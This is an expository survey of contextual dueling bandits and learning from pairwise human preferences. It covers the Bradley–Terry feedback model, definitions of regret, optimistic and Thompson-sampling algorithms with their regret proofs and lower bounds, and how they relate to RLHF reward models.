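# Regret guarantees for contextual dueling bandits and learning from pairwise human feedback

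## The problem, the feedback model and the definitions of regret

A contextual dueling bandit is a sequential decision problem in which a learning algorithm (the learner) sees a situation, offers two options, finds out which one somebody preferred, and tries to offer better options the next time. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, an older problem in which a gambler has to find the best-paying slot machine by playing several of them. Instead of a payout, the learner sees only which option won each comparison, or duel. People tend to find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to score either one, so the setting suits web search, recommendation and the training of language models on human preferences. The theory consists largely of regret bounds, which are proofs that the value the learner loses, compared with always offering the best option, stays below some formula.

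### One round

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the sea has tides. The system has five candidate answers and shows two of them side by side, and the user picks the second. The system records this choice, which does not indicate whether the second answer was good or merely less bad than the first. The choice also provides no information about the other three answers, except where they resemble the two shown.

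The prompt is the context and each candidate answer is an arm. In round $t$ of $T$, the learner sees a context $c_t$, chooses two of $K$ arms, $a_t$ and $b_t$ (it may choose the same arm twice), and receives a label $y_t$, which is 1 if the person preferred $a_t$ and 0 if the person preferred $b_t$. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) sets the problem up this way. A vector $\phi(c,a)$ of $d$ features describes each arm in its context; for a chatbot, it could be a neural network's summary of the prompt and the answer together. Prompts hardly ever recur, so the learner needs these features to apply what it learned from earlier prompts to new ones.

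In the theory, the labels depend on a latent (unobserved) reward $r(c,a)$ between $-B$ and $B$, which measures how good arm $a$ is in context $c$. The simplest assumption about its form is that it is linear in the features, $r(c,a)=\theta^\top\phi(c,a)$ for some unknown weight vector $\theta$. The learner then only has to estimate the $d$ entries of $\theta$, however many arms there are.

Papers vary in how each round's set of arms is generated and when the label arrives, or leave these details unstated. Saha, in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (2021), assumes that each set is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which rules out users whose questions drift over time. Most analyses also assume that the label arrives before the next context. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) criticises the earlier contextual papers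 for this assumption, because human raters and complex evaluation pipelines often return labels late.

### From latent reward to a choice

Something has to connect the reward to the label, and in most of this literature it is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_t=1)=\sigma\big(r(c_t,a_t)-r(c_t,b_t)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$, called the link function, turns a difference in reward into a probability. Equivalently, each arm has weight $e^{r}$ and wins with probability equal to its share of the two arms' total weight.

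If the two arms have equal reward, each wins with probability 0.50. The better arm wins with probability 0.73 if the gap is 1, 0.88 if it is 2, and 0.99995 if it is 10. At a gap of 10, the worse arm wins about one duel in 22,000, so a learner that has seen the better arm win a thousand duels in a row can hardly tell that gap from a gap of 15. The bound $B$ therefore matters more than it seems to. Verma and colleagues assume rewards between −1 and 1, so the gap is at most 2 and the better arm never wins with probability above 0.88.

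Pairwise choices can be random for two reasons. Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, describe a person who perceives each arm's reward with some random error and picks whichever arm looks better at that moment. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), this gives exactly the Bradley–Terry model. Gaussian errors give the closely related Thurstone–Mosteller model, which has a different link function. The randomness can also come from differences between users, so a win probability of 0.73 can mean that 73% of users prefer the first answer, each without any doubt. The formula is the same, but this second reading makes it less obvious that a single reward number exists for everyone to perceive.

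Under this model, a learner can only find out differences in reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to the tides question leaves the gaps between them unchanged, and therefore every win probability too, so no amount of data can reveal the shift. The shift can even be different for each prompt, because a duel never compares answers to different prompts. In the linear model, the label depends on $\theta^\top(\phi(c,a)-\phi(c,b))$, so any feature that describes only the prompt cancels. If a fitted model gives 3 to an answer about tides and 1 to an answer about tax law, we therefore can't conclude that the first answer is better unless the form of the model excludes such shifts by assumption. This is why the error bound of Verma and colleagues covers the difference between two arms' rewards, not the rewards themselves.

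Bengs and colleagues assume that the learner knows the link function, which fixes the scale of the rewards. If people's choices were twice as noisy as the assumed $\sigma$ implies, the fitted reward gaps would be half as large, but the order of the arms would be the same.

### Two ways of counting regret

Let $a_t^*$ be the arm with the highest latent reward in context $c_t$. The average regret of round $t$ is

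$$r(c_t,a_t^*)-\tfrac12\big[r(c_t,a_t)+r(c_t,b_t)\big],$$

and the weak regret is

$$r(c_t,a_t^*)-\max\{r(c_t,a_t),\,r(c_t,b_t)\}.$$

Summing either weak or average regret over the $T$ rounds gives a cumulative regret. The better of two arms is at least as good as their mean, so weak regret never exceeds average regret, and any upper bound on average regret also bounds weak regret. A bound is sublinear if it grows more slowly than $T$, so that the regret per round tends to zero.

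A single pair of answers is enough to show how weak regret and average regret differ. Suppose the best answer has reward 2, the worst has reward 0, and the learner shows these two in every round. The weak regret per round is 0, because the pair includes the best answer, while the average regret is 1. After a thousand rounds, the cumulative figures are 0 and 1,000. A learner could therefore have zero weak regret and still show every user a bad answer indefinitely.

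The right definition of regret depends on what the person does with the losing option. Someone who glances at two answers and uses the better one loses little by seeing the other. In contrast, *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) gives the example of clinical trials, where average regret is more useful if the inferior option has serious side effects.

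Without contexts, weak regret can be much easier to keep low than stricter measures of regret. In *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, Chen and Frazier (2017) constructed an algorithm for a fixed set of arms whose expected weak regret eventually stops growing. Their version for the stricter measure, which is zero only if both arms are the best arm, has a regret term that grows with $\log T$. With linear rewards and changing contexts, the advantage of weak regret disappears, at least in the worst case. Bengs and colleagues proved that every algorithm has weak regret of order at least $\sqrt{dT}$ on some problem, the same order as Saha's lower bound for average regret.

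Older papers measure regret on another scale, which matters when comparing bounds across papers. In *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue and Joachims (2009) defined the regret of each offered arm as the probability that the best arm would beat it, minus one half. In the example above, that is 0 for the best answer and 0.38 for the worst. Saha showed that for rewards between 0 and 1 the two scales agree up to constants: total regret in win probabilities, averaged over the two arms, is between $1/(4e)$ (about 0.09) and $1/2$ of total regret in latent reward. The agreement depends on rewards staying in a small range. An arm whose reward is 10 below the best arm's has a regret of 10 on the latent scale and just under 0.5 on the other, and an arm 100 below still has a regret of just under 0.5 on the second scale.

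### Choosing the pair

Every bandit algorithm must balance exploiting what it knows, by offering the arm that looks best so far, against exploring arms it knows little about, which may be poor. This conflict is unusually sharp in a duel. If one arm is strictly best, the only pair with zero average regret is that arm against itself, and the label from that duel is a coin flip that carries no information. To keep its average regret low, the learner must therefore eventually choose duels that teach it nothing.

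Saha explains why a standard bandit algorithm fails if it treats each pair as a single arm and counts a win for the first option as the reward. The pair with the highest expected reward is the best option against the worst, since the first option wins that duel most often. The algorithm would settle on that pair and incur average regret at a constant rate from then on.

The approach that works is to choose the second arm in relation to the first. Optimism is one of the two main ideas for making this choice. For each arm, the learner keeps an estimate of its reward and a margin of error, and it ranks arms by the upper confidence bound (UCB), which is the estimate plus the margin. An arm can rank high because it is good or because its margin is wide. If the margin is the reason, a few trials shrink it and the arm falls in the ranking. The algorithm of Verma and colleagues chooses the arm with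 the highest estimate as the first arm, and the arm with the highest UCB on its advantage over the first as the second.

Suppose arm 2 seems worse than the first arm by 0.2, give or take 0.1, and arm 3 seems worse by 0.5, give or take 0.9. At best, arm 2 is still worse by 0.1, but arm 3 could be better by 0.4, so the learner offers arm 3. After enough further duels, the margin of error for arm 3 might shrink to 0.3. Neither arm could then plausibly be better than the first, whose advantage over itself is known to be exactly zero, so the learner offers the first arm twice and stops exploring without needing a preset end time.

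The other idea, Thompson sampling, reaches a similar balance through randomness. The learner draws a random reward for each arm from a distribution that reflects its current uncertainty, then offers the arm with the highest draw. An arm that is probably bad but poorly known is still offered occasionally, and less often as evidence against it accumulates. Verma and colleagues have a version of this too, which draws each arm's advantage over the first arm from a normal distribution whose spread is proportional to the same margin of error. The choice between the two ideas can matter in practice. Sui, Zoghi and colleagues report in their 2018 survey, *Advancements in Dueling Bandits*, that RUCB, an optimistic algorithm for a fixed set of arms, is slow to let the best arm duel itself and so keeps accumulating regret for a long time. They judged Double Thompson Sampling, which uses random draws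 to choose both arms, to be the best method then available for small problems.

### From search rankings to language models

The framework began with search engines, where Yue and Joachims wanted to use clicks to improve a ranking function. Clicks are a poor absolute measure of a ranking's quality because users click on whatever is near the top. But when the results of two rankings are mixed into one list, clicks show quite reliably which ranking the user prefers. Yue and Joachims's algorithm compared the current ranking function with a random neighbour and took a small step toward the neighbour if it won. They proved that the algorithm's expected regret grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, assuming that users' choices depend on an unobserved, strictly concave value function.

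At about the same time, *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, treated the case of $K$ fixed arms and no context, such as a handful of ready-made ranking functions for a company's internal search. Regret in this case can be as low as order $K\log T$ divided by the margin by which the best arm beats the second best. Much of the work in the following years refined this case.

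*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) added contexts to the problem. Its learner competes with a set of policies, each a rule that assigns an arm to every context. Running an older algorithm with each policy as an arm would make the regret grow at least in proportion to the number of policies, which is typically huge. The paper's methods reduce this to a logarithmic dependence without assuming any latent reward. The algorithm with the best regret needs a lot of computation, because it has to keep track of every policy individually.

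The papers of 2021 and 2022 mostly returned to latent rewards and assumed they were linear. Under this assumption, Saha and then Bengs and colleagues obtained regret of order $\sqrt{dT}$ up to logarithmic factors. *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) is often grouped with these papers, but its result is broader, requiring only that the true preference probabilities belong to some class of functions the learner can search, such as linear functions.

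Verma and colleagues list fine-tuning language models among the uses of the framework, and present their error bound as a guarantee on the reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Two dueling-bandit papers from September 2026, *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* and *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, cite the RLHF literature alongside the older bandit work.

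RLHF usually has three stages. First, people compare pairs of responses generated by a language model. Developers then train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, by making the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model (here called the policy) so that its responses score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The bandit covers the first two stages and the loop between them, in which the learner chooses a pair to show, updates its estimates from the answer and chooses the next pair. It matches the second stage closely, since Verma and colleagues train their network with the same Bradley–Terry loss, plus a term that keeps the weights near their initial values. It matches the first stage less closely,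 because a bandit learner uses all earlier labels to pick each pair from a list, whereas RLHF developers commonly sample both responses from the current model and collect the labels in large batches. The third stage has no counterpart in the basic bandit, because a learner that knows the best arm can simply offer it.

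## Proofs for linear rewards

The theory is most complete for linear rewards, $\theta^\top\phi(c,a)$. The upper and lower regret bounds nearly match, and the main upper bound follows from a fairly short calculation.

### What the proof assumes

The usual proof assumes that $\lVert\theta\rVert\le 1$ and $\lVert\phi(c,a)\rVert\le 1$, so every reward lies between −1 and 1. It also assumes that the learner knows the link function $\sigma$ and that, regardless of earlier rounds, the person prefers $a_t$ with probability equal to $\sigma$ of the reward gap. This last assumption fails if a rater gets tired, repeats the last answer out of habit, or mislabels on purpose, and corrupted labels need different proofs.

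The most demanding assumption is that rewards are linear in known features. For a chatbot, the features might come from a frozen neural network. If people care about factual accuracy and the network's features don't encode it, no choice of $\theta$ gives the right rewards, and regret can grow in proportion to $T$. In general, the assumption that the true reward function is among those the learner considers is called realizability.

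The proof also uses a constant $\kappa$, the largest value of $1/\sigma'$ over all pairs of arms. The slope $\sigma'$ is the rate at which the win probability changes with the reward gap, so a large $\kappa$ means that the outcomes of some duels are nearly certain and their labels give little information about the size of the gap. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest gap is 2, and $\kappa$ is about 9.5 for the Bradley–Terry model. For this model $\kappa$ is never below 4, and it would be about 22,000 if gaps could reach 10. Most papers use $\kappa$ or $\mu$ for the smallest slope, which is the inverse of $\kappa$ as defined here, so the formulas below convert their results to this definition.

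### From labels to a margin of error

As Saha and Gopalan (2020) pointed out in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, the feedback from duels is the same as in a logistic regression whose input is the difference of the two feature vectors. Write $z_s=\phi(c_s,a_s)-\phi(c_s,b_s)$ for the difference in round $s$. The label is then

$$y_s=\sigma(z_s^\top\theta)+\varepsilon_s,$$

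where the noise $\varepsilon_s$ averages to zero, whichever pair the learner chose.

The learner fits $\theta$ by maximum likelihood, that is, it picks the weights that make the observed labels as probable as possible. Without some restraint this can fail. After a single duel, for example, the likelihood keeps rising as the weights go to infinity in the direction of the winner. One remedy is to search only weight vectors of length at most 1 and to add a small penalty. The estimate $\hat\theta_t$ minimizes

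$$L_t(u)=-\sum_{s<t}\Big[y_s\log\sigma(z_s^\top u)+(1-y_s)\log\sigma(-z_s^\top u)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2\kappa}\lVert u\rVert^2 .$$

The information matrix $V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}z_sz_s^\top$ summarizes the learner's data so far. It is large in directions that past duels have compared often and small in the others. The corresponding norm, $\lVert v\rVert_{V}=\sqrt{v^\top Vv}$, gives more weight to errors in well-explored directions.

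Let $\Delta=\hat\theta_t-\theta$ be the estimation error. The slope of $\sigma$ is at least $1/\kappa$ over the relevant range, so $L_t$ curves upward at least as strongly as $V_t/\kappa$. Moving from $\theta$ to $\hat\theta_t$ therefore changes the gradient of $L_t$ by a substantial amount:

$$\tfrac1\kappa\lVert\Delta\rVert_{V_t}^2\le\big(\nabla L_t(\hat\theta_t)-\nabla L_t(\theta)\big)^\top\Delta\le-\nabla L_t(\theta)^\top\Delta .$$

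The second inequality holds because $\hat\theta_t$ is the minimizer, so $L_t$ cannot fall on the way from $\hat\theta_t$ toward $\theta$. The gradient at the true weights consists of noise and the penalty, $\nabla L_t(\theta)=-\sum_s\varepsilon_sz_s+(\lambda/\kappa)\theta$. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and dividing by $\lVert\Delta\rVert_{V_t}$ gives

$$\lVert\hat\theta_t-\theta\rVert_{V_t}\le\kappa\,\Big\lVert\sum_{s<t}\varepsilon_sz_s\Big\rVert_{V_t^{-1}}+\sqrt\lambda .$$

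Only the accumulated noise is left to control. Ordinary regression theory doesn't apply, because the learner picked each $z_s$ in response to earlier labels. A standard inequality for sums of this kind (a self-normalized martingale bound) covers such adaptive choices. Setting $\lambda=4$, it shows that with probability at least $1-\delta$, in every round up to $T$,

$$\lVert\hat\theta_t-\theta\rVert_{V_t}\le\beta,\qquad \beta=\frac\kappa2\sqrt{d\log\!\Big(1+\frac Td\Big)+2\log\frac1\delta}+2 .$$

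The true weights therefore lie in an ellipsoid around the estimate, narrow in well-explored directions and wide in the others. Its radius $\beta$ is of order $\kappa\sqrt{d\log T}$. The $\sqrt d$ comes from controlling noise in $d$ directions at once, and the $\kappa$ comes from converting errors in probability into errors in reward.

For the difference $z$ between any two arms, applying Cauchy–Schwarz again gives $|z^\top(\hat\theta_t-\theta)|\le\beta\,w(z)$, where $w(z)=\lVert z\rVert_{V_t^{-1}}$ is the uncertainty of that comparison. The bound $\beta\,w(z)$ is the margin of error that an optimistic algorithm needs.

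Papers restrain the weights in different ways. Saha starts with a warm-up phase of random duels, long enough that $V_t$ has no weak direction and the estimate is close to the truth. Di, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, replace the warm-up with a penalty. They also repair a gap in earlier proofs for the generalized linear model, which assumed without proof that the likelihood equation has a solution. But they assume that the slope of the link stays above a positive constant everywhere. The logistic function only satisfies this on a bounded range, so their argument still needs something to keep the estimate bounded.

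### Choosing the pair and bounding one round

Under the optimistic rule introduced earlier, the learner picks the greedy arm $x_t$, which has the highest estimated reward, and a rival $x'_t$ that maximizes $\hat\theta_t^\top x+\beta\,w(x-x_t)$. Let $w_t = w(x_t-x'_t)$ be the uncertainty of the chosen pair, and let $x^*_t$ be the arm with the highest true reward.

The best arm was available as a rival and lost to $x'_t$ on the optimistic score. Hence

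$$\theta^\top(x^*_t-x_t)\le\hat\theta_t^\top(x^*_t-x_t)+\beta\,w(x^*_t-x_t)\le\hat\theta_t^\top(x'_t-x_t)+\beta w_t .$$

The margin of error also limits how much worse the rival can be than the first arm:

$$\theta^\top(x_t-x'_t)\le\hat\theta_t^\top(x_t-x'_t)+\beta w_t .$$

Average regret is the shortfall of the first arm plus half the difference between the first arm and the rival. Adding the two inequalities in those proportions gives

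$$\text{average regret}\le\tfrac32\beta w_t-\tfrac12\hat\theta_t^\top(x_t-x'_t)\le\tfrac32\beta w_t,$$

since the greedy arm's estimated reward is at least the rival's. Di and colleagues prove the same constant for a version of the rule with a bonus of $2\beta$ instead of $\beta$.

So the learner incurs large regret only in rounds where the comparison is uncertain, and uncertain comparisons are also informative. If the learner offers the same arm twice, $w_t=0$ and the bound is zero, so under the assumptions the learner does this only when that arm is the best.

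### Adding up the rounds

A duel multiplies the determinant of the information matrix by exactly $1+w_t^2$. The determinant can't grow without limit, because each $z_t$ has length at most 2, so after $T$ rounds it has grown by a factor of at most $(1+T/d)^d$ (again with $\lambda=4$). Taking logarithms, and using $w^2\le2\log(1+w^2)$ for $w\le1$, gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^Tw_t^2\le2d\log\!\Big(1+\frac Td\Big).$$

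This result, known as the elliptical potential lemma, limits the sum of the squared uncertainties. With 10 features and 10,000 rounds, the sum is at most 138. Each comparison with $w_t\ge0.5$ adds at least 0.25 to it, so the learner can face at most 552 such comparisons, whatever the sequence of contexts.

The regret bound involves $w_t$ and not its square. One more use of Cauchy–Schwarz turns the budget into $\sum_tw_t\le\sqrt{2dT\log(1+T/d)}$, and therefore

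$$R_T\le\tfrac32\,\beta\sqrt{2dT\log(1+T/d)},$$

which is of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. One factor of $\sqrt d$ comes from the radius of the ellipsoid and the other from the budget.

The constants are large. With 10 features, $\kappa=9.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound exceeds the worst possible regret, 2 per round, until about round 300,000.

### One round worked through

Suppose there are two features and three arms, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.7, 0.7). The current estimate is $\hat\theta=(0.6,0.2)$, the information matrix is diag(20, 4), and $\beta=1$. The learner knows the first weight more precisely than the second. Within the ellipsoid, the first weight ranges from 0.38 to 0.82 and the second from −0.3 to 0.7.

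The estimated rewards are 0.60 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.56 for C, so A is the greedy choice. To find its rival, the learner computes the uncertainty of each difference:

- A − B = (1, −1), so $w=\sqrt{1/20+1/4}=0.55$ and B's optimistic score is 0.20 + 0.55 = 0.75.
- A − C = (0.3, −0.7), so $w=\sqrt{0.09/20+0.49/4}=0.36$ and C's optimistic score is 0.56 + 0.36 = 0.92.

C has the higher score, and A's own score is only 0.60, so the learner offers A against C. The average regret of this round is at most 1.5 × 0.36 = 0.53.

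The information matrix gains the term $zz^\top$ for $z=(0.3,-0.7)$, whatever the person answers. The uncertainty of A against C falls from 0.356 to 0.336, and that of A against B falls from 0.548 to 0.518, even though B wasn't in the duel. A duel between two arms reduces uncertainty about every comparison that involves the same features, which is why the bound doesn't contain the number of arms.

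The value $\beta=1$ is much smaller than the proof requires. For two features and 1,000 rounds, the formula gives more than 20. With a radius that large, B would be the rival because the uncertainty would outweigh the estimates. Experimenters usually tune $\beta$ instead of using the formula, so the theorem does not cover the algorithm they run.

### Three rules built on the same ellipsoid

Maximum-Informative-Pair (MaxInP), which Saha and Gopalan introduced and Saha later published in revised form, treats the two arms alike. The learner first builds a set of promising arms, which are those that could beat every other arm within the margin of error. It then offers the two whose comparison is most uncertain. In the worked round, B could beat A (−0.40 + 0.55 is positive) but not C (−0.36 + 0.22 is negative), so the learner excludes B and again offers A against C.

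The best arm always belongs to the promising set, and comparing it with either chosen arm is no more uncertain than comparing the two chosen arms with each other. Each chosen arm is therefore at most $2\beta w_t$ worse than the best, and so is their average. Summing over rounds as before gives regret of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$.

Saha's version needs independently drawn arm sets because the warm-up relies on random pairs to explore all directions. The warm-up's length is inversely proportional to the square of the smallest eigenvalue of the average $zz^\top$ over these pairs. For feature vectors of length at most 1, that eigenvalue is at most $2/d$, so the warm-up lasts at least on the order of $d^3$ rounds. This doesn't affect the rate in $T$, but with thousands of feature dimensions, the warm-up would need more human labels than one could realistically collect.

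CoLSTIM, the algorithm of Bengs and colleagues, chooses the first arm with some randomness and the rival by optimism. For the first arm, it perturbs each arm's estimated reward with random noise scaled by that arm's uncertainty, then picks the arm with the highest result. The noise follows the distribution that the preference model assumes for human perception (Gumbel noise for Bradley–Terry), so the algorithm imitates a person choosing among all the arms. In the worked round, if A's noise is 0 and C's is 0.5, C's perturbed reward is 0.75, and C becomes the first arm with A as its rival.

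The proof needs two restrictions on the noise. The algorithm cuts off large values, and it draws noise separately for each arm with a probability that shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$; otherwise all arms share one draw. Bengs and colleagues point out that the cut-off can be arbitrarily small, which makes the first choice essentially greedy. Choosing the rival optimistically is therefore enough for the guarantee, and any advantage of the randomness has to be shown in experiments. Their theorem gives expected regret of order $d\sqrt T$, provided that the arms in every round span the whole feature space.

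They improve this to $\sqrt{dT}$ under the extra condition that the sum of $\lambda_{\min}^{-1/2}$ over the rounds stays below a constant times $\sqrt T$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix. This holds if the eigenvalue grows in proportion to $t$, so that even the least explored direction keeps receiving a fixed share of the information. Bengs and colleagues note that dense context vectors satisfy the condition, citing work on ordinary bandits.

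That justification carries over poorly to duels, because low regret is incompatible with the extra condition, at least when the arms are fixed. In an ordinary bandit, the learner measures an arm's own features, which don't vanish as its choices improve. A dueling learner measures the difference between two arms' features, and a good learner increasingly pairs the best arm with itself, which makes the difference zero. Suppose the arms never change and one is clearly best. Regret of order $\sqrt T$ allows only about $\sqrt T$ rounds with two different arms, and the matrix grows only in those rounds. The eigenvalue therefore grows no faster than about $\sqrt t$, so the sum reaches about $T^{3/4}$ and the condition fails.

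Di and colleagues propose a symmetric rule that offers the pair maximizing the sum of the two estimated rewards plus $\beta w$. In the worked round, A and C score 1.52, A and B score 1.35, and B and C score 0.98. The average regret of a round is at most $\beta w_t$ under this rule, compared with $1.5\beta w_t$ for the greedy arm with its rival and $2\beta w_t$ for MaxInP. All three rules pick A and C in this round, so the bounds differ more because of the proofs than because of the choices.

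### Saving a factor of √d

The radius $\beta$ contains $\sqrt d$ because the ellipsoid covers every direction, but only ten comparisons matter in a round with five answers. For one direction fixed in advance, the noise is of constant order, and covering all the comparisons among $K$ arms over $T$ rounds multiplies the bound by only about $\sqrt{\log(KT)}$. This argument does not directly apply here because the learner chooses pairs based on earlier labels, so the directions depend on the noise.

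Saha's second algorithm, Stagewise-Adaptive-Duel (Sta'D), removes this dependence by dividing the data into stages, a technique from earlier work on linear bandits. At stage $s$, the learner looks for a pair whose margin of error exceeds $2^{-s}$. If it finds one, it compares that pair and assigns the label to stage $s$. Otherwise, it discards arms that are clearly worse than the best at that stage's level of precision and moves to the next stage, where the threshold is half as large. Whether a duel is assigned to a stage depends on features and on labels from earlier stages, not on labels from the same stage. The noise within a stage therefore behaves as if the learner had fixed its comparisons beforehand.

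The resulting regret is of order $\kappa\sqrt{dT\log K}$. Sup-CoLSTIM, a staged version of CoLSTIM, achieves the same rate in $d$, $T$ and $K$ without the eigenvalue condition. The lower-order terms can be large, however. Sta'D's warm-up includes $32\kappa^4d^2$ divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the average $zz^\top$, which for 10 features and $\kappa=9.5$ comes to more than 100 million rounds. Staged algorithms also discard information, because each estimate uses only the labels from its own stage.

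### Using the variance of the labels

The Variance-Aware Contextual Dueling Bandit (VACDB) of Di and colleagues also works in layers, but it adapts the margin of error to how noisy the labels turn out to be. Each exploratory duel gets a weight that evens out its contribution to its layer. The learner then estimates the variance of the labels from the residuals of its own fit, and narrows $\beta$ where the variance is low. Once no uncertain pair remains, it applies the symmetric rule. There is no warm-up, and an adversary may choose the arm sets. If $v_t$ is the variance of the label in round $t$, regret is of order

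$$\kappa d\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_tv_t}+\kappa^2d .$$

Di and colleagues present this as an improvement for easy problems, where one arm wins most duels and $v_t$ is close to zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the improvement is smaller than it looks. The variance of a label, $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, is also the slope of the logistic function, so $v_t$ is never below $1/\kappa$. The leading term is therefore at least $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$, which grows as comparisons become more certain. They also say that regret is only of order $d$ if comparisons are deterministic, but the link function would then have to be a step function, which violates their assumption of a positive slope. Regret fell in their simulations when they scaled up the rewards, so the growth in the bound may come from the proof rather than the algorithm. Other proofs remove $\kappa$ from the leading term.

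A second limit is that any learner that does well ends up comparing arms of nearly equal reward. The labels from these comparisons have variance close to 1/4, and at that variance the bound is no better than the standard one.

### Sampling instead of optimism

In *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Li, Zhao and Gu (2024) replace the ellipsoid with random sampling. Their algorithm, FGTS.CDB, independently draws two weight vectors from a probability distribution over the weights that fit the past labels, and offers the best arm under each. In the worked round, C beats A whenever the second weight is more than 0.43 times the first. The estimated ratio is slightly lower than that, so it wouldn't be unusual for A to be best under one draw and C under the other. If the same arm is best under both draws, the algorithm compares it with itself.

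Plain Thompson sampling can have too much regret in the worst case, because the draws aren't optimistic enough. The regret of the first arm, $\theta^\top(x^*_t-x_t)$, equals the amount by which the first draw overstates $x_t$'s advantage over the second arm, minus the amount by which it overstates the greatest advantage any arm has over the second arm. The first term is small if the draw fits the data. But the second term can be very negative if the draw is pessimistic about the best arm, and subtracting it then adds regret.

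The "feel-good" term corrects for this by raising the probability of drawing weight vectors that, in past rounds, would have given the best arm a large advantage over the arm chosen using the other draw. Li and colleagues' main change to the version for ordinary bandits is to include this opposing arm in the term. The two draws are independent, so the opposing arm doesn't depend on the draw being analyzed, and the proof can treat each draw separately.

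Expected regret is of order $d\sqrt T$. The theorem treats $B$, the bound on the length of $\theta$, as a constant, but tracking $B$ through the proof gives a factor of $e^B$. Since the largest reward gap is $2B$, $\kappa$ is roughly $e^{2B}$, so this factor is about $\sqrt\kappa$, compared with $\kappa$ in the ellipsoid argument. The theorem also requires exact draws and a prior without sharp jumps, such as a uniform one. In practice, Li and colleagues approximate the draws with noisy gradient steps. Each step must find the best arm again for every past prompt, which could be slow when there are many candidate responses.

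### The cost of reproducible comparisons

All these algorithms choose later pairs based on earlier labels, so two runs with different raters soon choose different pairs. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Saha and colleagues, 2026) requires two runs that share a random seed, but not their labels, to offer exactly the same pairs in every round with probability at least $1-\rho$. An auditor could then repeat a data collection with new raters and expect the same comparisons.

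Their algorithm for linear rewards, RepMaxInP, applies the MaxInP rule but updates its estimate only about $d$ times (up to logarithmic factors), whenever the determinant of the information matrix has grown by a factor of $e$. It rounds each new estimate to a randomly shifted grid that both runs share, so small differences in the labels usually don't change the rounded estimate. Rounding widens the margin of error, and the regret bound rises to order $\kappa d^3\sqrt T/\rho$. With $\rho=0.1$ and 10 features, this is 1,000 times the bound for MaxInP, ignoring logarithmic factors. Deb and colleagues leave open whether such a large increase is necessary.

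### What no algorithm can beat

Saha's lower bound rests on a reduction from linear bandits, in which the learner chooses one arm at a time and sees its reward plus noise. The reduction turns a dueling algorithm with very low regret into an algorithm for the linear bandit. Whenever the dueling algorithm selects a pair, the learner tries the two arms one after the other and reports the one with the higher noisy reward as the winner. With Gumbel noise, the reported winner follows the Bradley–Terry model, so the dueling algorithm receives the same kind of feedback as in a real duel. Over $2T$ rounds, the linear bandit's regret is exactly twice the total regret of the $T$ duels, where each duel's regret is the average of its two arms' regrets.

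A known lower bound for linear bandits, of order $\sqrt{dT}$ for $T\ge d^2$, therefore carries over, so no dueling algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order. This argument requires the linear-bandit bound to hold for Gumbel noise, but Bengs and colleagues proved a bound of the same order directly for weak regret. Saha also shows that the order stays the same if the learner can offer more than two arms at once and observes only the winner.

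Li and colleagues prove a higher bound, of order $d\sqrt T$, for problems in which the available arms fill the unit ball. A rough calculation explains the rate. Over $T$ duels the learner collects information of order $T$, spread over $d$ directions, so it can estimate each weight only to within about $\sqrt{d/T}$ and the whole vector to within about $d/\sqrt T$. If $\theta$ is about that long, the learner can hardly tell which way it points and loses about $d/\sqrt T$ per round, which adds up to $d\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds.

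Sta'D's upper bound of $\sqrt{dT\log K}$ is consistent with this, although it looks smaller than $d\sqrt T$. Covering a ball in $d$ dimensions requires a number of arms exponential in $d$, so $\log K$ is of order $d$ and the two rates match. Ignoring constants, $\kappa$ and the logarithms of $T$, a problem with 100 features and 5 arms has an upper bound of about $13\sqrt T$ and a lower bound of $10\sqrt T$. With $2^{100}$ arms, the upper bound is about $83\sqrt T$, close to the $100\sqrt T$ of MaxInP.

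A chatbot that chooses among a few candidate answers is thus in the easier case, while one that could give any answer is in the harder one. Regret also depends on the size of the features. Bengs and colleagues obtain $d\sqrt T$ even for weak regret when the only limit on a feature vector is that each entry is at most 1, because the vector can then be as long as $\sqrt d$.

The following table leaves out logarithmic factors in $T$ and $d$. All the results assume linear rewards, known features and a known link function.

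| Result | Further assumptions | Regret | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy arm and optimistic rival (derived above) | Weights and features of length at most 1 | Average, with high probability | $\kappa d\sqrt T$ |
| MaxInP (Saha) | Arm sets drawn independently from one distribution; warm-up | Average, with high probability | $\kappa d\sqrt T$ |
| Sta'D (Saha) | As for MaxInP; $K$ arms; longer warm-up | Average, with high probability | $\kappa\sqrt{dT\log K}$ |
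| CoLSTIM (Bengs and colleagues) | Arms span the feature space in every round; warm-up; $\kappa$ constant | Average, expected | $d\sqrt T$ |
| CoLSTIM with eigenvalue condition (Bengs and colleagues) | As for CoLSTIM; every direction keeps gaining information | Average, expected | $\sqrt{dT}$ |
| Sup-CoLSTIM (Bengs and colleagues) | As for CoLSTIM; $K$ arms | Average, expected | $\sqrt{dT\log K}$ |
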